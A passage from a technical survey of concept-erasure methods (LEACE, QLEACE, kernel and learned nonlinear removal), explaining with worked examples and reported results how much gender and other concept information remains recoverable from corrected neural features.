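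For the four-point data, Ravfogel and colleagues use four classes with the weights α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1), one for each quadrant. At the point (1, −1), the scores are 0, −2α, 0 and 2α, so the fourth class has the highest score. With α = 3, its probability is already 0.995. The second classifier can then recover Z completely by learning only that Z is 1 in the second and fourth quadrants and 0 in the other two.

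Their Theorem 3.4 generalises this example. Suppose linear boundaries divide the feature space into K regions, and everyone in the same region has the same gender. Then for any η > 0, there is a softmax classifier with K classes whose labels provide more than 1 − η bits of usable information about gender. The maximum is one bit when half the people are women. The theorem holds however well the features are guarded against linear predictors.

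With enough classes, the condition is easy to meet. A softmax classifier could have one class for each stored biography and always pick the biography whose feature vector xᵢ is closest to the input x, since that biography has the highest score 2xᵢ·x − ‖xᵢ‖². The practical question is how few classes are enough.

The researchers trained softmax layers with 2 to 64 outputs on BERT features that RLACE had corrected, each together with a second classifier that predicted gender from the layer's labels. With 4 to 8 outputs, the labels revealed almost all the information about gender. But these layers were trained to reveal gender, and their labels did not correspond to professions. The paper gives no multiclass results for ordinary profession classifiers, and those tested on pairs of professions leaked far less information about gender than their adversarial counterparts. The experiment therefore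 shows that a small softmax layer can expose gender, but not that one trained to predict professions will.

*LEACE* acknowledges this kind of leak in a footnote and correctly notes that two stacked classifiers are not a linear model, so its proof is unaffected. But a researcher who publishes a classifier's probabilities or labels cannot control whether someone trains another classifier on them.

### A linear head before and after refitting

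A downstream model can also treat women and men differently even if no one tries to recover gender from its output. *LEACE* tests this on the biographies, using logistic regression on BERT features to predict all 28 professions. It measures the gap in true positive rate between women and men for each profession, then combines the gaps into one number by taking their root mean square.

| | Accuracy | True positive rate gap |
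|---|---|---|
| Original features | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, head refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The second row appears to be for a head trained on the original features, since the paper contrasts it with refitting. For this head, LEACE more than halved the gap and lowered accuracy by two points. The classifier's bias also reflected the imbalance in the data less closely, with the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women falling from 0.867 to 0.392.

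Refitting the head on the corrected features recovered 0.8 points of accuracy, but it also undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. A company that inserts LEACE in front of its existing classifier could therefore get a much fairer result than one that gives the corrected features to others who will train their own classifiers. These results come from one dataset and one encoder, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

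The gap can return without violating the guarantee, which covers only the averages over all women and all men. Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men in a dataset are nurses, and the rest are surgeons. A head classifies people as nurses if their score is positive. If its scores average 1 for female nurses and −1 for female surgeons, the average over all women is 0.6. After LEACE, the average over all men must also be 0.6. Male nurses could average 1.4 and male surgeons 0.4, but then the head would classify a typical male surgeon as a nurse. Other combinations also give 0.6, so equal overall averages don't determine the size or direction of the gap within a profession.

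### A multilayer perceptron

Making the class means equal is sometimes enough to protect against every classifier. In the two-class example used to compare the projection methods, only x₂ matters after LEACE. If the features are normally distributed within each class, x₂ has mean 0 and variance 1 in both, so even an MLP cannot tell the classes apart. The same is true in any number of dimensions if the features are normally distributed within each class with the same covariance matrix, because a normal distribution is determined by its mean and covariance matrix.

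Now suppose that x₂ has variance 0.5 in the first class and 1.5 in the second, and everything else stays the same. LEACE uses only the class means and the overall covariance matrix. The variance of x₂ over both classes is still 1, so LEACE makes the same correction as before. But the corrected features are now more spread out in the second class. The best rule assigns a point to the second class if |x₂| is greater than 0.91. It correctly classifies 80% of the first class and 46% of the second, or 63% overall. An MLP can learn this rule with two hidden units, since |x₂| = max(0, x₂) + max(0, −x₂).

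An accuracy of 63% is not much better than chance, but real features may differ in variance along many directions. With ten independent features like x₂, the best rule assigns a point to the second class if the sum of their squares is greater than 8.2, and its accuracy is 88%. A BERT vector has 768 entries, so even smaller differences in variance could be enough to identify a person's gender almost every time.

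Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, trained MLPs to recover a concept from three kinds of features before and after applying LEACE. The first two are BERT features of the biographies and GloVe vectors of words with a male or female bias. The third kind represents tweets from the DIAL dataset, whose "race" label records whether a tweet is written in African-American English or Standard American English.

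| Features | Concept | Chance | MLP before LEACE | MLP after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, biographies | Gender | 53.5% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| GloVe, words | Gender | 50.0% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| DIAL, tweets | Race | 50.0% | 88.0% | 84.5% |

LEACE hardly protected these features against an MLP, although it made gender somewhat harder to learn. Saillenfest and Lemberger also computed the code length that Voita and Titov proposed, using 100,000 biographies. Encoding the gender labels took 2.7 kilobits with the original features and 15.7 kilobits with the features after LEACE, compared with about 100 kilobits without any features. An MLP therefore still needed relatively few labels to recover gender.

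Recovery was less complete in a study of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) took features from the middle layer of each model and trained a small MLP on 7,200 examples. After LEACE, the MLP predicted gender from the biographies with an average accuracy of 74.3%, compared with 53.9% for always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy ranged from 53.9% for Gemma-3-12B to 88.9% for Llama-3.2-3B.

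The lowest of these results probably reflects the MLP's failure to extract gender information that was still in the features. When Avitan and colleagues projected out further directions from the corrected Gemma features, accuracy rose to 60.6%. A projection cannot add information about gender, so the information must have been there before. The average of 74.3% may be too low for the same reason. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained on about 260,000 biographies, which could explain part of the difference between the two studies, though they also used different features.

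INLP deletes more directions than LEACE, and the MLP predicted the concepts less accurately after it. Avitan and colleagues averaged the MLP's accuracy over the 13 models and three concepts: gender, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the safety of a response. The MLP beat always guessing the most common answer by about 14 points after INLP and almost 19 points after LEACE. But the difference between the methods depends heavily on the concept. In Mistral-7B, the MLP's margin over this baseline for sycophancy was 0.3 points after INLP and 37 after LEACE. For gender, it was 29.5 points after INLP and 31.2 after LEACE. Removing more linear directions can therefore also remove nonlinear signal, but not reliably.

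Avitan and colleagues attribute some of the remaining signal to unequal class covariances, as in the example with x₂. If the classes differed only in their covariances, correcting the covariances would be enough to remove it.

An MLP trained for another task can also use what remains. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained MLPs to classify tweets in DIAL, a dataset balanced for race and sentiment, as happy or sad, and measured the same sum of differences as in Proposition 4.4. LEACE reduced it from 0.26 to 0.17, while accuracy barely changed, from 75.8% to 75.7%. The groups' shares of tweets labelled happy thus differed by 13 percentage points before LEACE and by 8.5 after it. Proposition 4.4 would not have limited this difference even if LEACE had met the proposition's assumption, because it covers only linear downstream classifiers.

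Consistent with these results, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) reports that a nonlinear probe can "readily recover" a sensitive attribute after linear removal. It also warns that removing too little can create a false sense of protection. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can protect features against every nonlinear classifier without damaging them, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the features could contain the concept in encrypted form, and finding it to remove it would be as hard as breaking the encryption.

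### A deep network

Researchers often correct the features at one layer of a deep network and let the remaining layers run as usual. Those layers can make a removed concept linearly accessible again. In the example with unequal variances, a layer with ReLU units can compute |x₂|, which averages 0.56 in the first class and 0.98 in the second. The class means differ again, so a linear probe on this layer's output could detect the concept that LEACE had removed from its input. A language model may also infer a removed property from neighbouring words. Either process could explain Elazar and colleagues' finding that later layers of BERT rebuilt information about parts of speech.

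*LEACE* therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which corrects the features at every layer:

1. Run the data through the network up to the first layer to be corrected.
2. Fit LEACE to the features there and correct them.
3. Run the next layer on the corrected features.
4. Fit a new correction to its output, and continue in this way to the last layer.

The order matters because each correction changes the features that later layers receive. If researchers fitted every correction on the original network and then applied them all at once, the later ones might no longer match the features and could fail to remove the concept. INLP is unsuitable for this procedure because it deletes so many directions that a language model corrected at several layers produces gibberish.

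The paper uses scrubbing to test how much three LLaMA models from Meta and four Pythia models from EleutherAI rely on parts of speech, which a separate program labelled. The corrections apply to the input of each transformer block, a group of layers that the model repeats many times. For each model, the paper uses about four million tokens to fit the corrections and another four million to measure how well the model still predicts text. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

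| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Scrubbing with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| Scrubbing with SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Word frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Removing parts of speech with LEACE harmed every model much more than removing the same number of random directions. *LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that the models rely on linearly encoded parts of speech. However, part of the damage could be due to the size of the change rather than the loss of part-of-speech information. A few random directions among hundreds or thousands usually contain very little of the variation in the features, and the directions that distinguish nouns from verbs may contain much more.

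The result depends on the removal method. LEACE and SAL both remove the linear information about parts of speech, but SAL ignores correlations between features, so it changes the features more than LEACE does. For LLaMA 7B, the loss rose by 1.04 bits with LEACE and by 2.55 bits with SAL. A researcher who had used only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

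LEACE may also damage models beyond removing part-of-speech information. The last row of the table gives the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. After scrubbing with LEACE, the LLaMA models' losses stayed well below this baseline, but the losses of all the Pythia models in the table were above it. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use word frequencies, so the increase in the Pythia models' loss probably reflects a more general breakdown.

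Scrubbing also leaves the network some ways to use the concept. Each transformer block contains nonlinear layers, which can use, for example, a difference in variance between classes before the next correction makes the class means equal again. The loss of a scrubbed model therefore measures its reliance on linearly accessible part-of-speech information, and the model may still be using nonlinear information.

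These networks had finished training before the researchers corrected them, so they could not adapt. *LEACE* suggests scrubbing a network during training as well, so that it would have to learn its task without the concept. The network might instead learn to encode the concept in a completely nonlinear form, and the paper leaves open whether it would.

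## Closed-form corrections beyond the mean: covariances and kernels

LEACE needs only the class means because a linear predictor's average output depends only on the average of the features. A quadratic predictor can also use squares such as x₁² and products such as x₁x₂, so protecting against it requires making the averages of these terms equal across classes too. One approach gives every class the same covariance matrix as well as the same mean. Another treats squares, products or more complicated functions as extra features and applies a linear removal method to the expanded set. Both keep some of the convenience of a formula, but neither protects against every nonlinear classifier.

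### Equal means and equal covariances

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the LEACE guarantee to polynomial predictors. A moment of order n is the average of a product of n features. The means are first moments, for example, and E[X₁²] and E[X₁X₂] are second moments. If every moment up to order N is the same in all classes, no polynomial predictor of degree N can beat the best constant predictor under any convex loss.

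The proof is the same as for linear predictors, except that a polynomial's average output is a weighted sum of moments, so it is the same in every class when the classes have equal moments. As with linear predictors, the condition is also necessary under cross-entropy. A correction that guards against quadratic predictors must therefore give all classes the same mean and covariance matrix.

*Representation Surgery* (2024) had already derived a map that gives one class the mean and covariance of another, for example to turn the features of a woman's biography into those of a man's. Quirke and Belrose's method, quadratic LEACE or QLEACE, moves all the classes to a common mean and covariance, chosen to keep the mean squared change as small as possible. The solution comes from optimal transport, the theory of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. With a single feature that has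 mean 0 in every class, the derivation is short:

1. Suppose the feature has standard deviation σᵢ in class i, and a map T gives it a new standard deviation s. The mean squared change is E[(T(X) − X)²] = s² + σᵢ² − 2Cov(T(X), X).
2. The covariance cannot exceed sσᵢ, and it reaches this value when T multiplies the feature by s/σᵢ. This is the cheapest map, and it costs (s − σᵢ)².
3. The average of these costs over the classes is lowest when s is the average of the σᵢ, weighted by how common each class is.

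In the unequal-variance example from the previous section, x₂ has variance 0.5 in the first class and 1.5 in the second. The standard deviations are 0.707 and 1.225, so the best common value is 0.966. QLEACE multiplies x₂ by 0.966/0.707, or about 1.37, in the first class and by 0.966/1.225, or about 0.79, in the second. Both classes then have variance 0.933, and the mean squared change is only 0.067. If x₂ is normally distributed within each class, this makes the two distributions identical, and the best classifier's accuracy falls from 63% to chance.

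With many features, the map for class i is

Tᵢ(x) = m̄ + Aᵢ(x − mᵢ), where Aᵢ = Σᵢ^(−1/2) (Σᵢ^(1/2) Σ̄ Σᵢ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σᵢ^(−1/2).

Here mᵢ and Σᵢ are the mean and covariance matrix of class i. The common mean m̄ is the overall mean, and Σ̄ is the common covariance matrix. The matrix Aᵢ does what the factor s/σᵢ does for one feature. Quirke and Belrose find Σ̄ by repeating an update until the matrix stops changing, and the formula then gives the maps.

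When the classes have the same covariance, Aᵢ is the identity, and QLEACE only shifts each class to the overall mean, as oracle LEACE does. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) applies the same result to steering, where researchers add a fixed vector to a model's features to change its behaviour. The fixed vector is optimal if the covariances are equal, but otherwise the full map is better.

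### What the label adds

A person whose x₂ is 1 gets a corrected value of 1.37 if they are in the first class and 0.79 if they are in the second. Applying QLEACE therefore requires knowing the concept label of every new input. A company that wants to hide applicants' gender from its own classifier would first have to ask every applicant their gender. The company could predict the labels instead, but the guarantee would not cover applicants whose gender it predicted wrongly.

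Even with correct labels, QLEACE can make the concept easier to recover if the features are not normally distributed. Suppose x₂ takes only whole values, with these probabilities:

| Value of x₂ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Second class | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The variances are again 0.5 and 1.5, and the best classifier is right 62.5% of the time. QLEACE changes the values of the first class to 0 and ±1.37, and those of the second to 0, ±0.79 and ±1.58. The means and variances now match, but every value except 0 occurs in only one class. A classifier that assigns 0 to the first class is right 87.5% of the time.

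Oracle LEACE has the same weakness as QLEACE. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* describes preliminary experiments in which deep networks trained from scratch on features corrected this way often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original features. LEACE applies the same function to every input, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the concept.

### Corrections that do not use the label

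A single linear correction P changes the covariance matrix of class i from Σᵢ to PΣᵢPᵀ. With two classes, the corrected covariances are equal only if P(Σ₁ − Σ₂)Pᵀ = 0. For the single feature x₂, the only solution is to multiply it by zero.

With more features, differences in opposite directions can cancel, but the correction still has to delete many dimensions. The matrix Σ₁ − Σ₂ maps every direction that P keeps to one perpendicular to all of them. If Σ₁ − Σ₂ is invertible, as it almost always is when estimated from enough data, P must delete at least as many directions as it keeps. For BERT's 768 features, a linear correction without labels would have to delete at least 384 dimensions to remove all quadratic information about gender, whereas LEACE deletes one.

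Quirke and Belrose therefore propose an approximation, ALF-QLEACE (approximate label-free QLEACE), which deletes only the directions where the covariances differ most:

1. Apply LEACE, so that the class means are equal.
2. Subtract the average of the class covariance matrices from the covariance matrix of each class.
3. Find the direction in which any of these differences is largest, and delete it.
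4. Recalculate the differences and repeat until a chosen number of directions is gone.

Deleting a direction never increases the variance in any other direction. But the smaller differences remain, and a classifier can combine them. In the previous section, ten independent features like x₂ let a classifier identify the class with 88% accuracy. Deleting two of them lowers this only to 86%.

Avitan and colleagues tested a similar correction, CovMatch, on the same 13 language models as LEACE. CovMatch first applies LEACE, then deletes the two directions in which the variances of the two classes differ most. The table shows the average accuracy of a small MLP trained to recover each concept.

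| Concept | Most common answer | After LEACE | After LEACE and CovMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Safety of a response | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |

Two extra directions were enough for sycophancy in almost every model. For safety, accuracy fell to the baseline for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 75.9% to 51.0%, but only from 83.7% to 82.1% for Llama-3.2-3B. For gender, the MLP kept nearly three quarters of its advantage over the baseline.

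Avitan and colleagues report that deleting more directions did not reduce the leakage further and began to harm other information they wanted to preserve. They conclude that the remaining differences in variance are noise. If so, the MLP must have recovered gender from something other than the covariances. But the signal could instead be spread over hundreds of small differences in variance, in which case deleting a third or fourth direction would barely have reduced the leakage.

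### Learning after quadratic removal

Quirke and Belrose tested their corrections on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFARNet, and one of house numbers, SVHN. The concept was the image's class, such as "ship", so a successful correction should make the class harder for a new network to learn. They trained MLPs and LeNet, a small convolutional network, on all three datasets. They also trained two modern architectures on CIFAR-10, the convolutional ConvNeXt V2 and the transformer Swin V2. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

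They measured difficulty with Voita and Titov's code length, which is longer when a network needs more data to learn the labels. They also tried a third kind of quadratic removal, which adjusts the pixels of the training images by gradient steps until the class means and covariances are almost equal. That method produces a corrected dataset but no formula for correcting new images.

The table gives their code lengths for CIFAR-10 after they had rescaled every pixel position to mean 0 and variance 1.

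| Network | Original images | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient steps | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

LEACE made the class harder to learn for all four networks, although the difference for ConvNeXt was no larger than the variation between runs. In the experiments without rescaling, LEACE slowed learning by a similar amount across architectures, and the width and depth of the network made little difference.

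QLEACE affected the MLP much more than LEACE did, raising its code length by 60%, but it cut ConvNeXt's code length by two thirds. In the runs without rescaling, ConvNeXt and Swin at first learned more slowly after QLEACE than after any other correction. After about 16 passes over the data, their loss dropped sharply, and they finished with a lower loss than networks trained on the original images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. It also happened with two- and three-layer MLPs on CIFARNet, so it does not require a modern architecture.

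Their explanation is that pixel values have a fixed range, so the original images of every class lie in the same box. QLEACE stretches and tilts the box differently for each class, and a flexible enough network can learn to recognise these shapes. This is the same effect as in the example with whole values, but in thousands of dimensions.

ALF-QLEACE cannot add information about the class, because it treats all images alike. But in most of the experiments without rescaling, it slowed learning less than LEACE alone, even though LEACE is its first step. Quirke and Belrose suspected that deleting directions with very high variance makes data easier to train on in general, which would offset the loss of class information. They tested this by rescaling the pixels first, as in the table, and found the results ambiguous. With rescaling, ALF-QLEACE slowed the MLP and LeNet more than LEACE did, and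 the other two networks less. For Swin, the standard deviation between runs was 1.20, far more than the difference between the two methods.

They conclude that the known quadratic methods are "unreliable and should be used with caution" and that LEACE reliably makes features harder to learn. Their final paragraph attributes backfiring to all the quadratic methods, but they report it only for QLEACE in their results. The warning matters most to someone training a new downstream model on corrected features. EleutherAI suspects that corrections using the label are safer when the downstream model is frozen, because it cannot adapt to the traces the label leaves.

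### Third moments and higher

The next step would be to match the third moments, but the number of moments grows very quickly with their order. With 768 features, there are 768 means and 768 × 769 / 2 = 295,296 distinct second moments. There are 768 × 769 × 770 / 6, or about 75.8 million, distinct third moments and about 14.6 billion fourth moments. The training set of Bias in Bios contains about 258,000 biographies, so there would be almost 300 third moments to match for every biography. Avitan and colleagues stopped at the covariances for this reason. They had about 7,000 examples for each correction, which they considered enough to estimate the strongest differences in covariance but not the higher moments.

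Matching third moments would also generally require a correction that is nonlinear within each class, so the simple formula for Aᵢ would no longer apply. QLEACE shifts and rescales each class, but shifting and rescaling a single feature cannot make a skewed distribution symmetric.

Matching more moments may not help much. In the example with whole values, both classes are symmetric after QLEACE, so their third and fifth moments are zero. Their fourth moments also happen to be equal, at about 1.74. So no polynomial predictor of degree five or less can beat a constant, but a classifier that recognises the individual values is still right 87.5% of the time.

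### Removing a concept in kernel space

A kernel method can use many more functions of the features without calculating each one. With just two functions, for example, we could replace the single feature x₂ with the pair (x₂, x₂²). In the example with normal distributions, the class means of this pair are (0, 0.5) and (0, 1.5). LEACE would replace the second entry with its overall average, giving (x₂, 1), from which no linear predictor can recover the class.

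For 768 features, the list of all features, squares and products, plus a constant, has 296,065 entries. Many linear methods, however, use data only through inner products, the sums obtained by multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The kernel trick replaces each inner product of two long lists with a function of the original features. For x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1), the ordinary inner product is 5, and the kernel (1 + x·y)² gives 36. The same number comes from writing out the lists

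φ(x) = (1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂)

for both points and taking their inner product. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), corresponds to a list with infinitely many entries, where γ controls how quickly the similarity falls with distance.

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* uses this trick to extend SAL, its method for deleting the directions that covary most with a concept. The kernel version, kSAL, still has a closed form:

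1. For n training examples, calculate an n × n matrix of kernel values between their features and another between their concept labels.
2. Multiply the two matrices and find the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. They give the directions in kernel space that covary most with the concept, each as a weighted sum of training examples.
3. Delete the first k directions and describe each example by its n − k remaining coordinates.

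*Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (2023) also derives a kernel correction from an eigenvalue problem. The correction is meant to make the features independent of a demographic attribute.

On the male- and female-biased GloVe words, nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender after SAL had deleted 30 directions. Deleting two directions with kSAL reduced the accuracy of a classifier with the same kernel to roughly chance (50%). Accuracy fell from 99.9% to 44.5% with a quadratic kernel and from 95.7% to 50.2% with a Gaussian kernel.

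The effect on profession classifiers was less consistent. With the quadratic kernel, kSAL narrowed the true positive rate gap on the biographies from 0.33 to 0.25 and left accuracy at 77%. With the Gaussian kernel, the gap widened from 0.23 to 0.31 while accuracy rose from 61% to 68%. The Gaussian classifier had overfitted badly, so deleting directions may have raised accuracy simply by making it less flexible.

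Kernel methods are also slow because their matrices grow with the square of the number of examples. With 15,000 examples, each matrix has 225 million entries, and training took about five hours on one processor. Ordinary SAL needed less than a second for the biographies. The researchers could not run kSAL on the full datasets.

### Returning to ordinary features

kSAL outputs a new list of coordinates, which a downstream model can use only if it is trained on them. Feeding corrected features back into a language model requires a vector in the original space that maps to them. Finding this vector is called the pre-image problem, and it often has no exact solution. In the short example, LEACE turned (x₂, x₂²) into (x₂, 1), which has an exact pre-image only when x₂ is 1 or −1, because the second coordinate must be the square of the first.

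The problem is worse with a Gaussian kernel. The similarity of a point to itself is exp(0) = 1, so every feature vector maps to a vector of length 1 in kernel space. An orthogonal projection shortens every vector it changes, so no feature vector maps exactly to a vector that the projection has changed.

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, extend RLACE, the game between a linear predictor and a projection, to kernel space. Solving this game exactly would be too slow for more than a few hundred examples, so they approximate the kernel space with 1,024 ordinary features and solve the game there by gradient steps. They then train an MLP with two hidden layers to output a vector in the original space whose kernel features are as close as possible to the projected ones. The method therefore no longer has a closed form, but any classifier can be tested on the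 vectors it produces.

The researchers removed gender from GloVe vectors with seven kernels, including two that combine the others. They hoped to find one kernel that would capture gender completely, so that no classifier could recover it afterwards. Before the removal, classifiers with each kernel predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy. The table gives the average accuracy after the removal, first for a classifier with the same kernel and settings, then for one with the same type of kernel but different settings, and then for an MLP with one hidden layer.

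| Kernel used for removal | Same kernel and settings | Same kernel, other settings | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 54% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 94% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 49% | 97% |
| Learned combination | 69% | 98% | 97% |
| Equal combination | 49% | 49% | 97% |

The protection hardly transferred. After removal with a polynomial kernel, changing only the settings of the classifier's polynomial kernel raised accuracy from 59% to 98%. A sigmoid classifier scored 49% after removal with every kernel, including the linear one, so its 49% after removal with the sigmoid kernel does not indicate good protection. An MLP recovered gender with 97% accuracy in every case.

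Ravfogel and colleagues' explanation is that each kernel, and each setting of a kernel, corresponds to a different list of functions. Removing gender from one list need not remove it from another. Some of the leakage may also come from their approximations, since even a classifier with the matching kernel could still recover some gender information (the 69% and 75% in the first column), which an exact removal would have prevented.

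The corrected vectors remained useful for other purposes. Their correlation with human judgements of word similarity fell only slightly, from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. On the biographies, removal with a Gaussian kernel lowered the accuracy of a linear profession classifier from 76.9% to 74.2%.

The researchers also measured how much more strongly male names were associated with science, relative to the arts, than female names were. This score fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 with every kernel, including the linear one, so the nonlinear kernels offered no advantage on this measure.

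### Equal means in kernel space and independence

Exact linear removal in kernel space would make the class means of the projected vectors Pφ(X) equal, which protects against classifiers that are linear in those vectors, but it would not make the features independent of the concept. In the short example, LEACE produced (x₂, 1). A classifier can square the first entry to recover what LEACE deleted and then identify the class with 63% accuracy, as before.

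*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2025) makes this criticism of both kSAL and kernelised concept erasure. It notes that linear removal would guarantee independence if the kernel mapped the features to an approximately normal distribution. For a categorical concept, the classes would also need equal covariances in kernel space, the same requirement that LEACE fails to meet in the original space.

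Equal means can guarantee independence if the correction r comes before the kernel instead of after it. A kernel is characteristic if any two distributions with the same mean in its feature space are identical, as is true of the Gaussian kernel. With such a kernel, if the mean of φ(r(X)) is the same in every class, then r(X) has the same distribution in every class, and no classifier can recover the concept from it. But r is now inside the nonlinear function φ, so its effect on the means is no longer a matrix multiplication. Akbari and colleagues show that the resulting problem has no closed-form solution, and they train r iteratively with the kernel dependence measure HSIC as the loss.

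## Learned nonlinear removal and what can be guaranteed

When no formula exists, researchers train a flexible correction, usually a small neural network, by gradient descent on a loss. The loss has to measure how strongly the corrected features r(X) still depend on the concept Z. It also has to measure what other information the correction destroys, because mapping every input to the same vector would remove all dependence. Methods differ mainly in how they measure these two things.

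Learned nonlinear removal lacks the guarantee of LEACE, whose formula ensures that its condition is met, up to sampling error. Training a network may produce a poor solution, and even a loss of zero shows only that one measure of dependence is zero on the training data.

### Adversaries and coding rates

The oldest approach trains networks against each other. An adversary a learns to predict Z from r(X), while the encoder r and a task head learn to predict Y and to raise the adversary's loss:

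min over r and the head, max over a of L_task − λ L_adversary.

A gradient reversal layer lets a single update train all the networks. It passes the features to the adversary unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass.

The encoder only has to raise the current adversary's loss, which is a much weaker requirement than removing the concept. Suppose the adversary predicts "woman" when a feature is positive. The encoder can raise the adversary's loss by reversing the feature's sign, but a new classifier would recover gender as easily as before. The adversary then adapts, and the cycle can continue without removing any gender information. Simai and colleagues cite 2018 work by Elazar and Goldberg on this problem in practice, where classifiers trained afterwards can still recover the attribute.

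FaRM (2022) and its kernel version KRaM (2023) use a loss based on rate-distortion theory, which deals with how many bits it takes to store data to a given precision. For a normally distributed feature with variance v, a common formula for the number of bits is ½ log₂(1 + v/ε²), where a smaller ε means higher precision. Saillenfest and Lemberger describe both methods as spreading out the features within each concept class. If the overall spread stays fixed, the best result is reached when every class is as spread out as the whole dataset.

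In the earlier x₂ example, the two classes have variances of 0.5 and 1.5, and the overall variance is 1. With ε = 1, the classes need 0.29 and 0.66 bits, an average of 0.48, while the whole dataset needs 0.50. Making the variances equal closes the gap between 0.48 and 0.50, but it does not make the feature independent of the class. In the example with whole values, the classes had equal means and variances after QLEACE, and a classifier could still identify the class 87.5% of the time. A loss based only on variances would not penalize the remaining difference between the classes.

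Saillenfest and Lemberger also object that FaRM and KRaM learn functions that are invertible in principle. An invertible function cannot remove information, only make it harder to find. For example, Simai and colleagues tried to hide the toxicity of prompts in a language model's features with a linear map that matched means and covariances. New classifiers then detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy, down from 86.8%, but applying the inverse of the map first raised accuracy to 84.9%.

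### From cross-covariance to HSIC

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) generalises the condition that LEACE enforces. Akbari and colleagues derive it in four steps:

1. Choose a direction u in feature space and a direction v in label space, both of length 1. The covariance between uᵀX and vᵀZ is uᵀΣ_XZ v, and its largest possible value is the largest singular value of the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ.
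2. Add up the squares of all the singular values. This equals the sum of the squared entries of Σ_XZ, so it is zero exactly when every covariance is zero, as linear guardedness requires.
3. Replace uᵀX with f(X) and vᵀZ with g(Z), where f and g are functions of length 1 from the feature spaces of two kernels.
4. Add up the squared singular values of the cross-covariance between these larger spaces. The sum is HSIC.

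For n examples, the estimate is trace(KHLH)/n². K contains the kernel value for each pair of feature vectors, L contains the kernel value for each pair of labels, and multiplying by H subtracts the averages. The limit on the length of f and g keeps them smooth. Without it, a function with a sharp peak at each training example could covary with any labels, including random ones.

In the example of the four biographies, HSIC detects a dependence that the cross-covariance misses. After the projection, the women's remaining feature is 0 or 4 and the men's is 1 or 3, so the cross-covariance is zero. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2), and a label kernel that is 1 for two people of the same gender and 0 otherwise, HSIC is 0.056. With a Gaussian kernel ten times as wide, it is 0.00008. In theory, HSIC with a Gaussian kernel of any width is zero only under independence, but a badly chosen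 width can make HSIC too small to notice in a sample.

For a concept with two classes, HSIC with this label kernel is proportional to the squared distance between the class means in kernel space. That distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

### Matching distributions with a projection

Saillenfest and Lemberger minimise the MMD in their method LEOPARD, which keeps the correction as simple as possible. It is an orthogonal projection P = UUᵀ, where U has one column for each dimension to keep. The loss is

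γ‖UᵀU − I‖² + MMD²,

where the first term keeps the columns perpendicular and of length 1. To avoid relying on a single kernel width, they add up five Gaussian kernels, with widths from an eighth of the typical distance between points to twice that distance. Gradient descent enforces the first term only approximately, so after training they replace UUᵀ with the nearest exact projection.

In the better version of the method, a projection derived from LEACE first makes the class means equal, and the learned projection then removes further dimensions. The table shows the results for frozen BERT features of the biographies, with MLPs predicting both gender and profession. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy.

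| Correction | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD alone, 10 dimensions kept | 58.8% | 53.4% |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |

With 150 dimensions, LEOPARD gave slightly lower gender accuracy than FaRM or KRaM, and profession accuracy 10 to 14 points higher. However, FaRM and KRaM made gender harder to learn as measured by code length, since the code for the gender labels was 23% longer after FaRM than after LEOPARD, and 10% longer after KRaM. On GloVe word vectors, LEOPARD reduced gender accuracy to 51.8%, where chance is 50%, and the vectors' correlation with human judgements of word similarity fell only from 0.70 to 0.64.

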